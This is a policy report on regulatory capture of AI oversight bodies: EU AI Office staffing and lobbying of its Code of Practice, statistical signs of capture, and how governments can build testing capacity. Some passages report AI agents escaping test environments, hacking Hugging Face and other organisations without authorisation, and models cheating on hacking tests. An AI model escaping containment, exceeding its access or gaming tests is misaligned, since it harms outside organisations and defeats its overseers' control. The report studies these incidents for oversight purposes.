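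## How has the EU's AI Office been staffed, and how has it used its powers?

The European Commission's AI Office enforces binding rules, which the British and American bodies cannot do. But it seems to employ few people from AI labs, and it has struggled to hire specialists of any kind. It demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic within about ten weeks of gaining its enforcement powers. By early December 2026 the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations of both companies, though it had not opened either.

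### Slow hiring and modest pay

The Commission created the office by reorganising an existing unit. In May 2024 it chose Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, to head the office. It planned a staff of 140, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit, according to Euronews (2024).

Transformer reports that the AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay little tax, but UK AISI's top salary was worth about $196,000 at the time, and labs pay far more than either. Recruits must also be EU citizens, which rules out many lab researchers. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff left for UK AISI in 2025.

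Two senior posts stayed empty for a long time, including head of AI safety, which was vacant until December 2025, about 18 months after the office opened. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*).

The other post was lead scientific adviser, who guides the testing of advanced models. Applications closed in December 2024, and the Commission still hadn't filled the post a year later. Petropoulos and Reddel had urged it not to appoint one of its own officials. By August 2026 it had appointed an outsider, Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. He studies how to verify and control systems whose behaviour involves chance, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. Neither he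 nor Delescluse seems to have come from an AI lab.

The Commission has published only a rough idea of how many technical staff the office has. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the office employed more than 140 people. More than 40 worked in the safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). That implies at least about 20 technical staff in the unit, compared with more than 100 at UK AISI.

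No published figure shows how many of the office's staff came from labs. Transformer names three early recruits to the safety unit, too few to estimate the share from labs: Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI, and Simon Möller from Google.

When enforcement began, the safety and compliance units had a combined 71 people, and the Commission expected about 40 more posts to become available during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) described an additional 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. If these are the same posts, much of the new team was not yet in place.

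Even with 40 more people, the two units would have about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

### Who counts as independent?

The office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. A simple majority of the panel can issue a formal alert about a dangerous model, which allows the Commission to demand documents or evaluate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a company if a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse. A lab would therefore benefit from having sympathetic experts on the panel.

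The independence rule for the scientific panel covers only current ties to AI providers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from working for a provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, during their two-year term. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applied the same test at the time of application, so a researcher who had left a lab the day before applying could still have met it.

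The Commission relies on disclosure for everything else. Applicants had to declare their jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments above a certain size and relevant interests of close family members. The Commission publishes the declarations of those it appoints. An earlier draft of the regulation would have required experts to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). An expert who advised an investor in AI companies might have been ineligible under that draft but could be eligible under the final regulation.

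Most of the panel's members work in academia, but the rule does not exclude people who used to work at AI labs, such as Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both formerly of OpenAI. The research on SEC accountants suggests that loyalty to a former employer is strongest soon after someone changes jobs, which is when this rule offers the least protection. But a few former lab employees would struggle to steer a panel of 60 people with public declarations.

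### How industry took part in the Code

Before it had any enforcement powers, the office organised the drafting of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that the Commission released in July 2025. Regulators will assume that a company following the Code meets the corresponding legal requirements. A company therefore has much less reason to worry about a risk if the Code makes addressing it optional.

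Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, argues that model developers had much better access than everyone else. The developers met the chairs of the drafting groups in separate workshops. US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made up nearly half of those reportedly invited.

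About 350 other organisations joined crowded online meetings in which they could not unmute themselves. They had to submit questions in advance, and the office usually considered the ten with the most votes. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft. A participant said officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesman said that everyone involved had equal chances to contribute, through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with holding workshops only for developers.

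Separate meetings were not necessarily improper. The European Commission pointed out that the Code's safety rules apply to only a few companies, and those companies know best what a rule would require them to change. But the campaigners' sources say that the other participants never received the promised minutes. Without the minutes, they couldn't rebut the companies' arguments.

The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess and reduce. Google and Microsoft, in identically worded lobbying papers, asked the drafters to make this optional. The third draft, in March 2025, did so, requiring developers to check for discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

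The drafters could have reached this position without the lobbying. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group CDT, attributes the change to a narrow reading of the AI Act, under which a risk is systemic only if a model's high-impact capabilities cause it. Discrimination fits that definition poorly because much weaker models can discriminate too. CDT rejects this reading because the Act itself gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risks. The drafters had also warned in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that even passages they had left unchanged could still change.

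The shared wording shows that Google and Microsoft coordinated their requests, and the timing suggests that the drafters listened. This would be agenda-setting, but the campaign groups attribute it to lobbying and better access, not to former lab employees in the AI Office.

Industry did not get everything it wanted. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), a statement from a technology trade association, said the final Code still imposed "a disproportionate burden on AI providers". This is weak evidence that the office resisted industry pressure, since a trade association might say the same about almost any regulation.

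Companies seem to have fought hardest over copyright. A person at a nonprofit who followed the drafting said the companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance to the copyright rules. The third draft also softened those rules. Developers no longer had to investigate the copyright status of datasets they got from others, only to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

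### Consultants with technology clients

The AI Office hired few people from labs, but outside organisations with industry ties still helped with the drafting. The Commission paid two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a think tank, CEPS, to support the work. In 2023 Microsoft had chosen Wavestone to help French companies adopt its AI assistant. Accenture, which owns Intellera, sells AI services and works with several model developers. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the corporate members paying annual fees to CEPS.

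In June 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected contractors with a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). No outcome appears to be public.

The consultants mostly organised meetings and collected questions, but according to insiders they also reviewed or summarised participants' written comments for the drafters. Someone who summarises hundreds of comments can make an objection look important or marginal without drafting any of the Code. Nobody has shown that the consultants did this. Christoph Demmke, a specialist in conflict-of-interest policy, told the campaign groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict but could still be a political problem.

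The Ombudsman has opened an inquiry into another appointment, that of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's envoy for industrial AI (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*). The Commission says it assessed him thoroughly and that the post is unpaid. His job is to promote the use of AI in industry, so the case has little bearing on how the AI Office treats labs.

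### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Act's duties for developers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the office could not enforce them for another year. It spent that year advising companies and talking with them about technical compliance, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers of models already on the market when the duties began generally have until August 2027 to comply.

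Just before the AI Office's powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken out of test environments. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report by Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

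On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel, which was holding a special meeting about such incidents, that the first requests had gone to leading developers around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Among other things, the office asked whether developers run their models in environments that the models cannot escape, and whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU.

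The questions address the main failure, which is a mildly encouraging sign of the office's expertise. But the companies had already published the basic facts, so almost any regulator would have known to ask about containment. Judging whether the answers are adequate is a harder test of the staff.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that this was still the case on 6 December. The Commission had not fined any developer of a general-purpose model under the Act.

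### Law, staffing or politics?

The law best explains the office's pace so far. The office could not compel anyone to answer before August 2026, and its first big case raises a difficult legal question. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents because they happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A careful regulator would want to settle that question before accusing two companies that can afford a strong legal defense.

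The long vacancies for a head of safety and a scientific adviser affected enforcement less than their length might suggest, because for most of that time the office had no powers for them to use. It has since sent its first requests without much delay. But the staff shortage could now slow it down, because investigators will have to check technical claims about how the labs contained their agents, possibly in two cases at once. Lawfare notes that few outside evaluators are qualified to help.

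President Trump put political pressure on the EU in February 2025 by threatening tariffs on governments that fined American technology companies, and his administration later wrote to the Commission to object to the Code. However, the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros in the week before its AI powers began, and the AI Office's first two known targets are American. The Office would probably have chosen other targets first if it feared the US government.

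Politics and lobbying had more effect on the rules themselves. EU lawmakers have postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027, but left the AI Office's new powers unchanged. Corporate Europe Observatory says that lobbying had already weakened the duties on general-purpose models during the final negotiations over the Act in December 2023, when lawmakers left important safeguards to a voluntary code. If this is true, industry helped set the legal limits on the office before the office hired anyone.

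## How can one tell whether an AI oversight body is captured?

A decision that suits a lab isn't proof of capture, because the lab may have been right. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says an accuser should state what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that deliberate action by the industry could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of that shift. Nobody seems to have met this standard for UK AISI, the US testing centre or the AI Office, and most of the information needed to meet it is private.

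### What an accuser has to prove

The account of the public interest must be specific enough for a critic to show it is wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking it from the laws Congress has passed. The AI Office's equivalent is the EU AI Act. UK AISI and the US centre have no statute of their own, so someone alleging capture would have to use the aims ministers and presidents announce, which can change overnight. If a new government tells testers to put innovation first, gentler testing that would have departed from the old aim is consistent with the new one.

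It is harder to prove that the industry caused the shift. In 2011 a member of the US Federal Communications Commission left for the cable company Comcast, just over a year after casting pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Carpenter and Moss consider capture plausible here but unproven. They are equally wary of an 1892 letter that scholars have often cited as evidence of capture, in which the lawyer Richard Olney told a railway president that the federal railway commission would come round to the railways' view. The letter shows only what one interested lawyer expected. A leaked email in which a lab executive called a government tester "friendly" would be weak evidence for the same reason.

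A decision that benefits the industry is not enough to show capture. In 1927 American radio regulators refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competition, and historians came to treat this as a classic case of capture. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* summarises research that found no sign of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

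Requiring intent also excludes much of what people call cultural capture. If a tester absorbed a lab's assumptions while working there, but the lab never planned to influence the government that way, it isn't capture by this definition, even if the public suffers. Geoffrey Irving's "AI lab blinders" would not count. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, because they think false accusations are more common. That is reasonable for assigning blame, but a government deciding whom to hire should care about the harm whether or not a lab intended it.

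New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct American airline regulator, comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive.

Among the three AI bodies, the closest case to capture is probably the weaker wording on discrimination in the EU's Code of Practice, which Birhane and colleagues say "was diluted at each stage". The AI Act provides a measure of the public interest, and the text moved towards the industry's position after Google and Microsoft lobbied for the change. But only the drafters' notes and correspondence could show whether the lobbying persuaded them. The case involves no known former lab employee, so even proof of capture would tell us little about hiring.

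Capture can also be partial. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if the regulator still leaves the public better off, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose UK AISI, which costs £66 million a year, could prevent £200 million of harm a year. If industry influence reduced that benefit by £50 million, the institute's benefit would still exceed its cost by £84 million a year, and the government should repair it. If influence reduced the benefit by £150 million, the public would lose £16 million a year and would do better to close or replace the institute. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare.

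### Seven signs

Direct proof of capture is scarce, so outsiders have to look for patterns. None of the signs below proves capture, because each has at least one innocent explanation.

| Sign | Data needed | Is it public? | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer adverse findings about some developers | Results of all evaluations, including unpublished ones | Partly | Their models are safer, or testers had less access to them |
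| Fewer adverse findings when testers used to work for the developer | Who tested each model, and their past employers | No | Managers give former insiders the best-defended models |
| Long delays before publication | Dates of the finding, the warning to the developer and the publication | Usually only the last | The developer needs time to fix the flaw |
| Softer wording after a developer comments | Drafts, comments and reasons for changes | Not for test reports | The developer corrected an error or removed dangerous details |
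| Rules that rely on industry's evidence | Submissions, successive drafts and reasons for changes | Partly | Companies know the technology best |
| Many more meetings with labs than with their critics | Who met whom, when and about what | Rarely, for testers | Testing a model requires talking to its developer |
| Officials who join a lab soon after decisions that favour it | Dates of decisions, job talks and departures | Departures often are; job talks are not | A change of government, or the end of a fixed posting |

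### How many evaluations would it take?

The first two signs are the most direct, but they require a lot of data. Suppose testers with no ties to a developer report a serious flaw in 60% of their evaluations, while the developer's former employees do so in only 40%. A researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. The number of evaluations needed in each group is:

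n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 94.1

The researcher therefore needs about 95 evaluations in each group, or 190 in all. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The next part of the formula measures how much results vary by luck, and the last part is the square of the gap. Detecting a gap half as large, from 55% to 45%, would take about 390 evaluations in each group.

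UK AISI has published far fewer. Its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes only nine whose title or summary names the model examined. Four are about Anthropic's models, three about OpenAI's and two about Chinese models. The nine appeared over about two years, and at that rate AISI would take about 40 years to reach 190. The US centre has published at least seven evaluations of named models, three of them jointly with UK AISI, and the AI Office appears to have published none. With ten evaluations in each group, a researcher would have at most about a 15% chance of detecting the fall from 60% to 40%.

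The UK AI Security Institute has run many more tests than it has described in separate posts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools two years of results, and someone with access to the institute's files could count each test separately. But tests of the same model tend to give similar results, so each extra one adds less information. If the institute had tested 50 models in four ways each, and results for the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 200 tests would provide about as much information as 80 independent ones.

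None of the nine posts names a Google model in its title or summary, although UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind and Irving used to work there. Chance could explain this, though it looks suspicious. If each of the seven posts about American models had been equally likely to concern Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, at least one company would be missing about 17% of the time. The institute has also found gaps in the safeguards of Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times.

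Even a large sample could mislead if managers assign the work unevenly. Suppose every tester, whatever their background, finds a serious flaw in 80% of weakly defended models and 30% of well-defended ones. Testers without lab ties examine 60 weakly defended models and 40 well-defended ones, and report flaws in 60 (48 + 12). Lab alumni, whom managers trust with the hardest jobs, examine 20 weakly defended models and 80 well-defended ones, and report flaws in 40 (16 + 24). This gap is the same as the one in the formula, even though the alumni were no more lenient than the other testers.

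Counting adverse findings also fails when every model does badly. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI caught all five models it examined cheating on hacking tasks, so every developer has an adverse rate of 100%. A researcher would have to compare how often each model cheated, how thoroughly the testers looked and how bluntly they described the result.

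The oversight body could look for bias more efficiently by giving the same evidence to two testers, one an alumnus of the developer and one not, with neither seeing the other's verdict. Both would judge the same model, so differences between models would no longer matter. In the best case, where the alumnus is sometimes more lenient than the other tester but never stricter, about 40 such pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40%. The oversight body would have to run this test itself, because outsiders don't have the evidence.

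Researchers should choose which signs of capture to check before they look at the data. Checking seven signs at three bodies means 21 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, there is a 66% chance of at least one false alarm even if none of the bodies is captured. An accuser who can choose among the signs afterward can therefore probably find one that suggests capture. *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, by the legal scholar Coglianese, warns that people's values and assumptions affect where they see capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* argues that people who lose a policy dispute use the label more than those who win.

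### Delays, drafts and departures

The other signs can be checked with fewer cases, since even one document could reveal capture. If a lab emailed the oversight body asking it to remove a finding, and the body's report then omitted that finding, the email and report would be better evidence of capture than many evaluations.

UK AISI's disclosure of its own accident is a rare case in which the delay between noticing a problem and publishing it can be measured. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and the institute published its account seven days later, on 4 August. That speed is impressive, but the institute was admitting its own mistake, so the case doesn't show how quickly it would publish a finding that embarrassed only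 a lab.

A better test is the finding it published on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A thoroughly captured institute would have been unlikely to publish such an unfavourable finding about a named lab's new product. But the delay is hard to interpret without knowing when the testers found the problem. They may have published within a week of finding it, or they may have known before the launch and let customers use the model for more than three weeks without a public warning.

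There are good reasons for some delays. The government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says the institute works with companies to strengthen their safeguards, and publishing a flaw before the company fixes it could help attackers. The institute also says several of its teams worked on new security measures after its accident, which may have left them less time to write reports.

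Rules leave more public evidence than tests do. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* analysed 2,664 comments that businesses, universities, civil society groups and others sent to US agencies in 40 AI-related consultations. In comments of the same length, universities cited about 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil society groups about 2.3 times as many. Only 38 commenters accounted for 55% of the citations to the commenters' own work, and ten of those 38 were businesses.

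This weakens the theory that companies dominate the written record, but it doesn't show whose evidence officials used. The researchers couldn't test that because many of the consultations had not led to rules. Counting how often officials mention comments wouldn't show this either. The paper cites a study of 854 American rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Researchers would need to match each comment to a change in the draft and then find out why officials made the change.

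An official's move to a lab soon after a decision about that lab is weak evidence of capture unless the oversight body's decisions were unusually favourable to the lab. If a testing body examines a lab's models every two months, any official who leaves for that lab will do so within two months of a decision about it.

### How the three bodies compare

"Unknown" in this table means that no public evidence seems to exist, not that the body has a clean record.

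| Sign | UK AISI | US testing centre | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings by developer | Critical of Anthropic and OpenAI; no separate post on a Google model | Reports on individual models since June 2025 all concern Chinese ones | No findings published; information requests to leading developers |
| Findings by testers' past employers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delay before publication | Seven days for its own accident; otherwise mostly unknown | Unknown; White House officials halted reviews in June 2026 | No published findings to measure |
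| Edits at a developer's request | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for investigations; the Code changed as Google and Microsoft had asked |
| Whose evidence enters rules | Writes no binding rules | Invites public comments on guidelines; their effect is unknown | Developers had better access to the Code's drafters |
| Meetings | Unknown for testers | Unknown for testers | Separate workshops for developers; participants say promised minutes never arrived |
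| Exits after favourable decisions | Leung and Irving did not go straight back to labs | Kelly joined Anthropic soon after leaving; no favour shown | No move to a lab known |

The second row matters most to the dispute about hiring, and it has an unknown for all three bodies. The AI Security Institute advertises the lab alumni on its staff but doesn't publish who worked on which evaluation. That is reasonable, because naming people who know how to get weapons advice from a chatbot could put them at risk. It could publish totals without names, but each company has so few alumni there that even totals might identify someone.

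The AI Office has the most suspicious entries for rules and meetings, partly because it has published the most about how it makes rules. Campaigners could count its unequal workshops only because it held a public consultation.

### When politics looks like capture

A few reports can be enough to reveal a very large change, as the US centre's record shows. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since the Commerce Department renamed the American institute in June 2025, the centre has published at least five reports on Chinese models and none on an American one. If those seven reports had appeared in random order, the chance of the two on American models coming first would have been 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

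The policy almost certainly changed, and American labs benefited. But the White House had told the centre to study Chinese models, and White House officials later told it to stop publishing reviews. Anyone alleging capture would still have to show that the labs were behind those instructions.

Moss and Carpenter describe two similar cases. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, many people saw the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, as a typical captured agency. Christopher Carrigan found that some of the pressure to favour industry came from voters and from legislators, who had given the agency aims that could conflict. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied mine safety and found that political appointees changed how strictly the agency enforced the rules, beyond any effect of industry influence.

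A change of government can help distinguish political control from capture. A captured body would probably be lenient with labs under either party, while a politically controlled one would change with the government and might be harsh to a lab the government disliked. The American record fits political control better on both points. But the two can overlap, as they did when executives' phone calls persuaded President Trump to shorten the proposed review period for new models. Investigators therefore need to know who asked for an instruction as well as who gave it.

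Foreign politics can also distort the figures. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe 17 days without new American models. Someone who counted British evaluations by month might see a dip during that period and conclude that the institute had become more lenient.

### When a small budget looks like capture

An underfunded tester can look lenient because it finds less. If each attempt to break a model's safeguards has a 2% chance of success, a team with the budget for 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of finding a way through, while a team with the budget for ten has about an 18% chance. The second team will clear many more models even if it is just as honest. The US centre has a much smaller budget than UK AISI, so comparing their adverse findings without adjusting for effort would be unfair to the US centre.

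A lack of money should weaken all of a body's tests, including those of Chinese models that anyone can download. If its tests of American models were weaker than the others, a small budget alone wouldn't explain it. Investigators could compare the hours, attempts and computing power used to test each model, but the US centre doesn't routinely publish those figures.

Procedure can have a similar effect. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Old and New Capture* argues that American agencies can fail even when their staff are committed to the public interest, because Congress, presidents and courts have imposed dozens of procedural requirements on them. The AI Office may face a version of this problem if it must settle what the AI Act's research exemption means before it can act against a lab.

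But a small budget can also be a result of capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* counts an agency's lack of money to enforce policy as a possible outcome of capture, but only if industry influence helped cause the shortage. For the US centre, that would require evidence that labs lobbied Congress to keep its budget at $10 million. The public evidence points the other way for at least one lab, OpenAI, which asked the government to strengthen the centre.

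## Can government build technical capacity without lab alumni?

A government can do most of the work of an AI oversight body without lab alumni. Universities, intelligence agencies and shared public teams already employ people with many of the necessary skills. The scarcest skill outside the labs is drawing out what the newest models can do, and a government that won't hire lab alumni for this has to teach it. Using independent evaluators is quicker, but many of them come from labs too.

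### Universities and the institutes they host

The EU AI Office found its lead scientific adviser at Oxford, and UK AISI also recruits from universities. Academics can design experiments and spot weak statistics, and those skills were enough to find some of the faults in Anthropic's safety arguments. Many academics seem to have little practice with the newest models, perhaps because they lack access or money, but those who join UK AISI get both.

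Academics who only advise can be outnumbered. Von Knebel cites the expert group that wrote the EU's guidelines on AI ethics. Only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and one participant complained of its "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped proposed red lines on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens.

Canada and Singapore rely more on research organisations. Singapore's AI safety institute is a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's began in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of UK AISI's yearly budget. Much of its research goes through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity. These organisations already have scientists, equipment and their own pay scales, so the government doesn't have to build a new agency.

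A university-hosted institute can lead serious tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reports that Singapore and Britain led a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, including the main testing and analysis. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Teams that designed their own tests but depended on others for computing, data, funding or model access achieved at most partial independence. The EU AI Office had the opposite problem in the joint exercises, where it ran tests that others had designed. Besides good scientists, an institute therefore needs computing power that nobody can withdraw and a lab's permission to test unreleased models. A host university can supply the computing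 power but can't grant that permission.

### Intelligence agencies and national laboratories

AI labs lack some of the knowledge that testers need. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, worked with Anthropic on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. Anthropic's engineers knew how to build the filter, but they needed the government's scientists to tell them which questions were dangerous. Anthropic said in August 2025 that the filter had classified 96% of conversations correctly in early tests.

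UK AISI has drawn on similar expertise from GCHQ, both for its former interim director and for help redesigning its tests after the August accident.

However, these agencies have their own interests. They publish little, and an oversight body that did the same would be harder for outsiders to check. An agency that breaks into foreign networks may also want to use a powerful hacking model itself, which would give it a reason to keep that model available. And its experts still need colleagues who understand AI models. A power grid specialist can say whether a model's plan for an attack would work, but may not be able to tell whether a bad plan means the model lacks the knowledge or the test was badly run.

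### Training graduates

Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, came from Harvard, not from a lab. His career shows that a graduate can learn this work in government, but some of his senior colleagues had worked at labs, so it doesn't show that a government could teach the work without lab alumni.

A government that trains its own testers also needs a way to judge their skill without relying on a famous employer's name. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest borrowing from forensic science, where examiners prove their skill on test cases, sometimes hidden among real ones. AI testers could be given a model with a planted flaw to see which of them find it. Nobody yet certifies AI testers this way.

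Training graduates doesn't remove the temptation of future jobs, as the American patent examiners hired straight from university showed.

### France's shared team

France pools specialists so that each regulator doesn't have to find its own. PEReN (the "centre of expertise for digital regulation") is a public service that provides data scientists to ministries and independent regulators. France's Ministère de la Culture put PEReN's staff at about twenty experts around the time of its 2021 report, and the team has grown since. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2023* counts 70 projects that year. Among other things, the team helped the media regulator draft technical standards for age checks on pornographic sites, advised on France's position on the EU AI Act, and began testing generative AI.

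Pooling works well when many regulators each need a data scientist for only a few weeks a year. Together they can keep one busy, and each can reuse tools built for the others. In 2025 France applied the same idea to AI safety by creating INESIA, an evaluation institute that links PEReN with three other public bodies.

With so many projects, PEReN can't easily spend months attacking one model. It also sees little of what happens inside a lab. A decree the French government drew up in 2025 sets out how the team may automatically collect publicly accessible data for its research. This data can show how a chatbot behaves in public, but not how its developer tested it.

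PEReN's funding is insecure too. It has no budget line of its own, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate, which promotes French business, pays for its staff and running costs. The ministry could cut that funding to protect a French AI company, even if it had hired no one from the company. In the same report, PEReN asked for secure funding of its own.

### Paying more and hiring faster

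All these routes work better if a government can pay specialists more than other officials and hire them before they accept another job. UK AISI has unusual freedom over pay. A French government circular of January 2024 set a common pay policy for digital jobs across ministries, and PEReN expected it to help with recruitment.

In the United States, agencies use separate powers to hire faster and to pay more. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when candidates are scarce or the need is critical, but it doesn't raise the salary. To pay more, an agency can seek permission to use "critical position pay", which can bring a scarce specialist's salary up to a cabinet secretary's.

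Pay also affects how much of a team is fully trained. If graduates need a year of training and leave after three years, a third of the team is always in training. If better pay keeps them for six years, only a sixth is. The salary has to be high enough to keep people longer, but it doesn't have to match a lab's.

Even some supporters of private regulation think governments can recruit well. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser now at OpenAI, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that fixed pay scales and slow hiring can hold agencies back. But he thinks the British and American institutes "staffed themselves ably", so he doesn't count recruitment among the problems unique to government. Both institutes hired lab alumni, however, so their success is better evidence that flexible hiring helps than that governments can manage without alumni.

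### Buying expertise from independent evaluators

A government could leave the testing to outside evaluators such as METR, but many of the people doing the work would still be lab alumni. METR's founder came from OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. AllMind's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including all other costs, so outside expertise isn't necessarily cheap.

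Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the labs' staff. Members of the two groups often know each other socially and think alike about AI's risks. An official worried about cultural capture would gain little by hiring a lab alumnus as a contractor instead of an employee.

Evaluators also depend on labs for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says they may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead labs to deny them access to future models. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires outside evaluations only if a company can find qualified assessors, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

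In September 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access its employees have. It then chose the consultancy Accenture to build an evaluation practice. Charnock and colleagues favour giving such evaluators the same access as a lab's senior staff, but warn that evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to the staff or want more work from the company.

If a government pays evaluators itself, the lab no longer controls their fees, but the government still has to judge whether they did a good job. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, a report from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, therefore recommended that the federal government learn to run evaluations itself, as a backstop to private auditors.

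### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would stop labs from choosing their own auditors. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job.

Suppose there are five accredited auditors. Four would each have a 20% chance of passing a risky model, and the fifth, more lenient, would have a 60% chance. If the lab can choose its auditor, it picks the lenient one, and its model has a 60% chance of passing. If the clearinghouse assigns auditors at random, the chance falls to 28%. Auditors would also have less reason to be lenient, since pleasing a lab would no longer win them repeat business.

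The main objection is that a lab with something to hide could stay out. A lab that disliked its audits could also leave and stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues would make fees compulsory and put them in a pooled fund that the companies don't control. One of their models is the system under which American drug companies pay for official reviews of new medicines.

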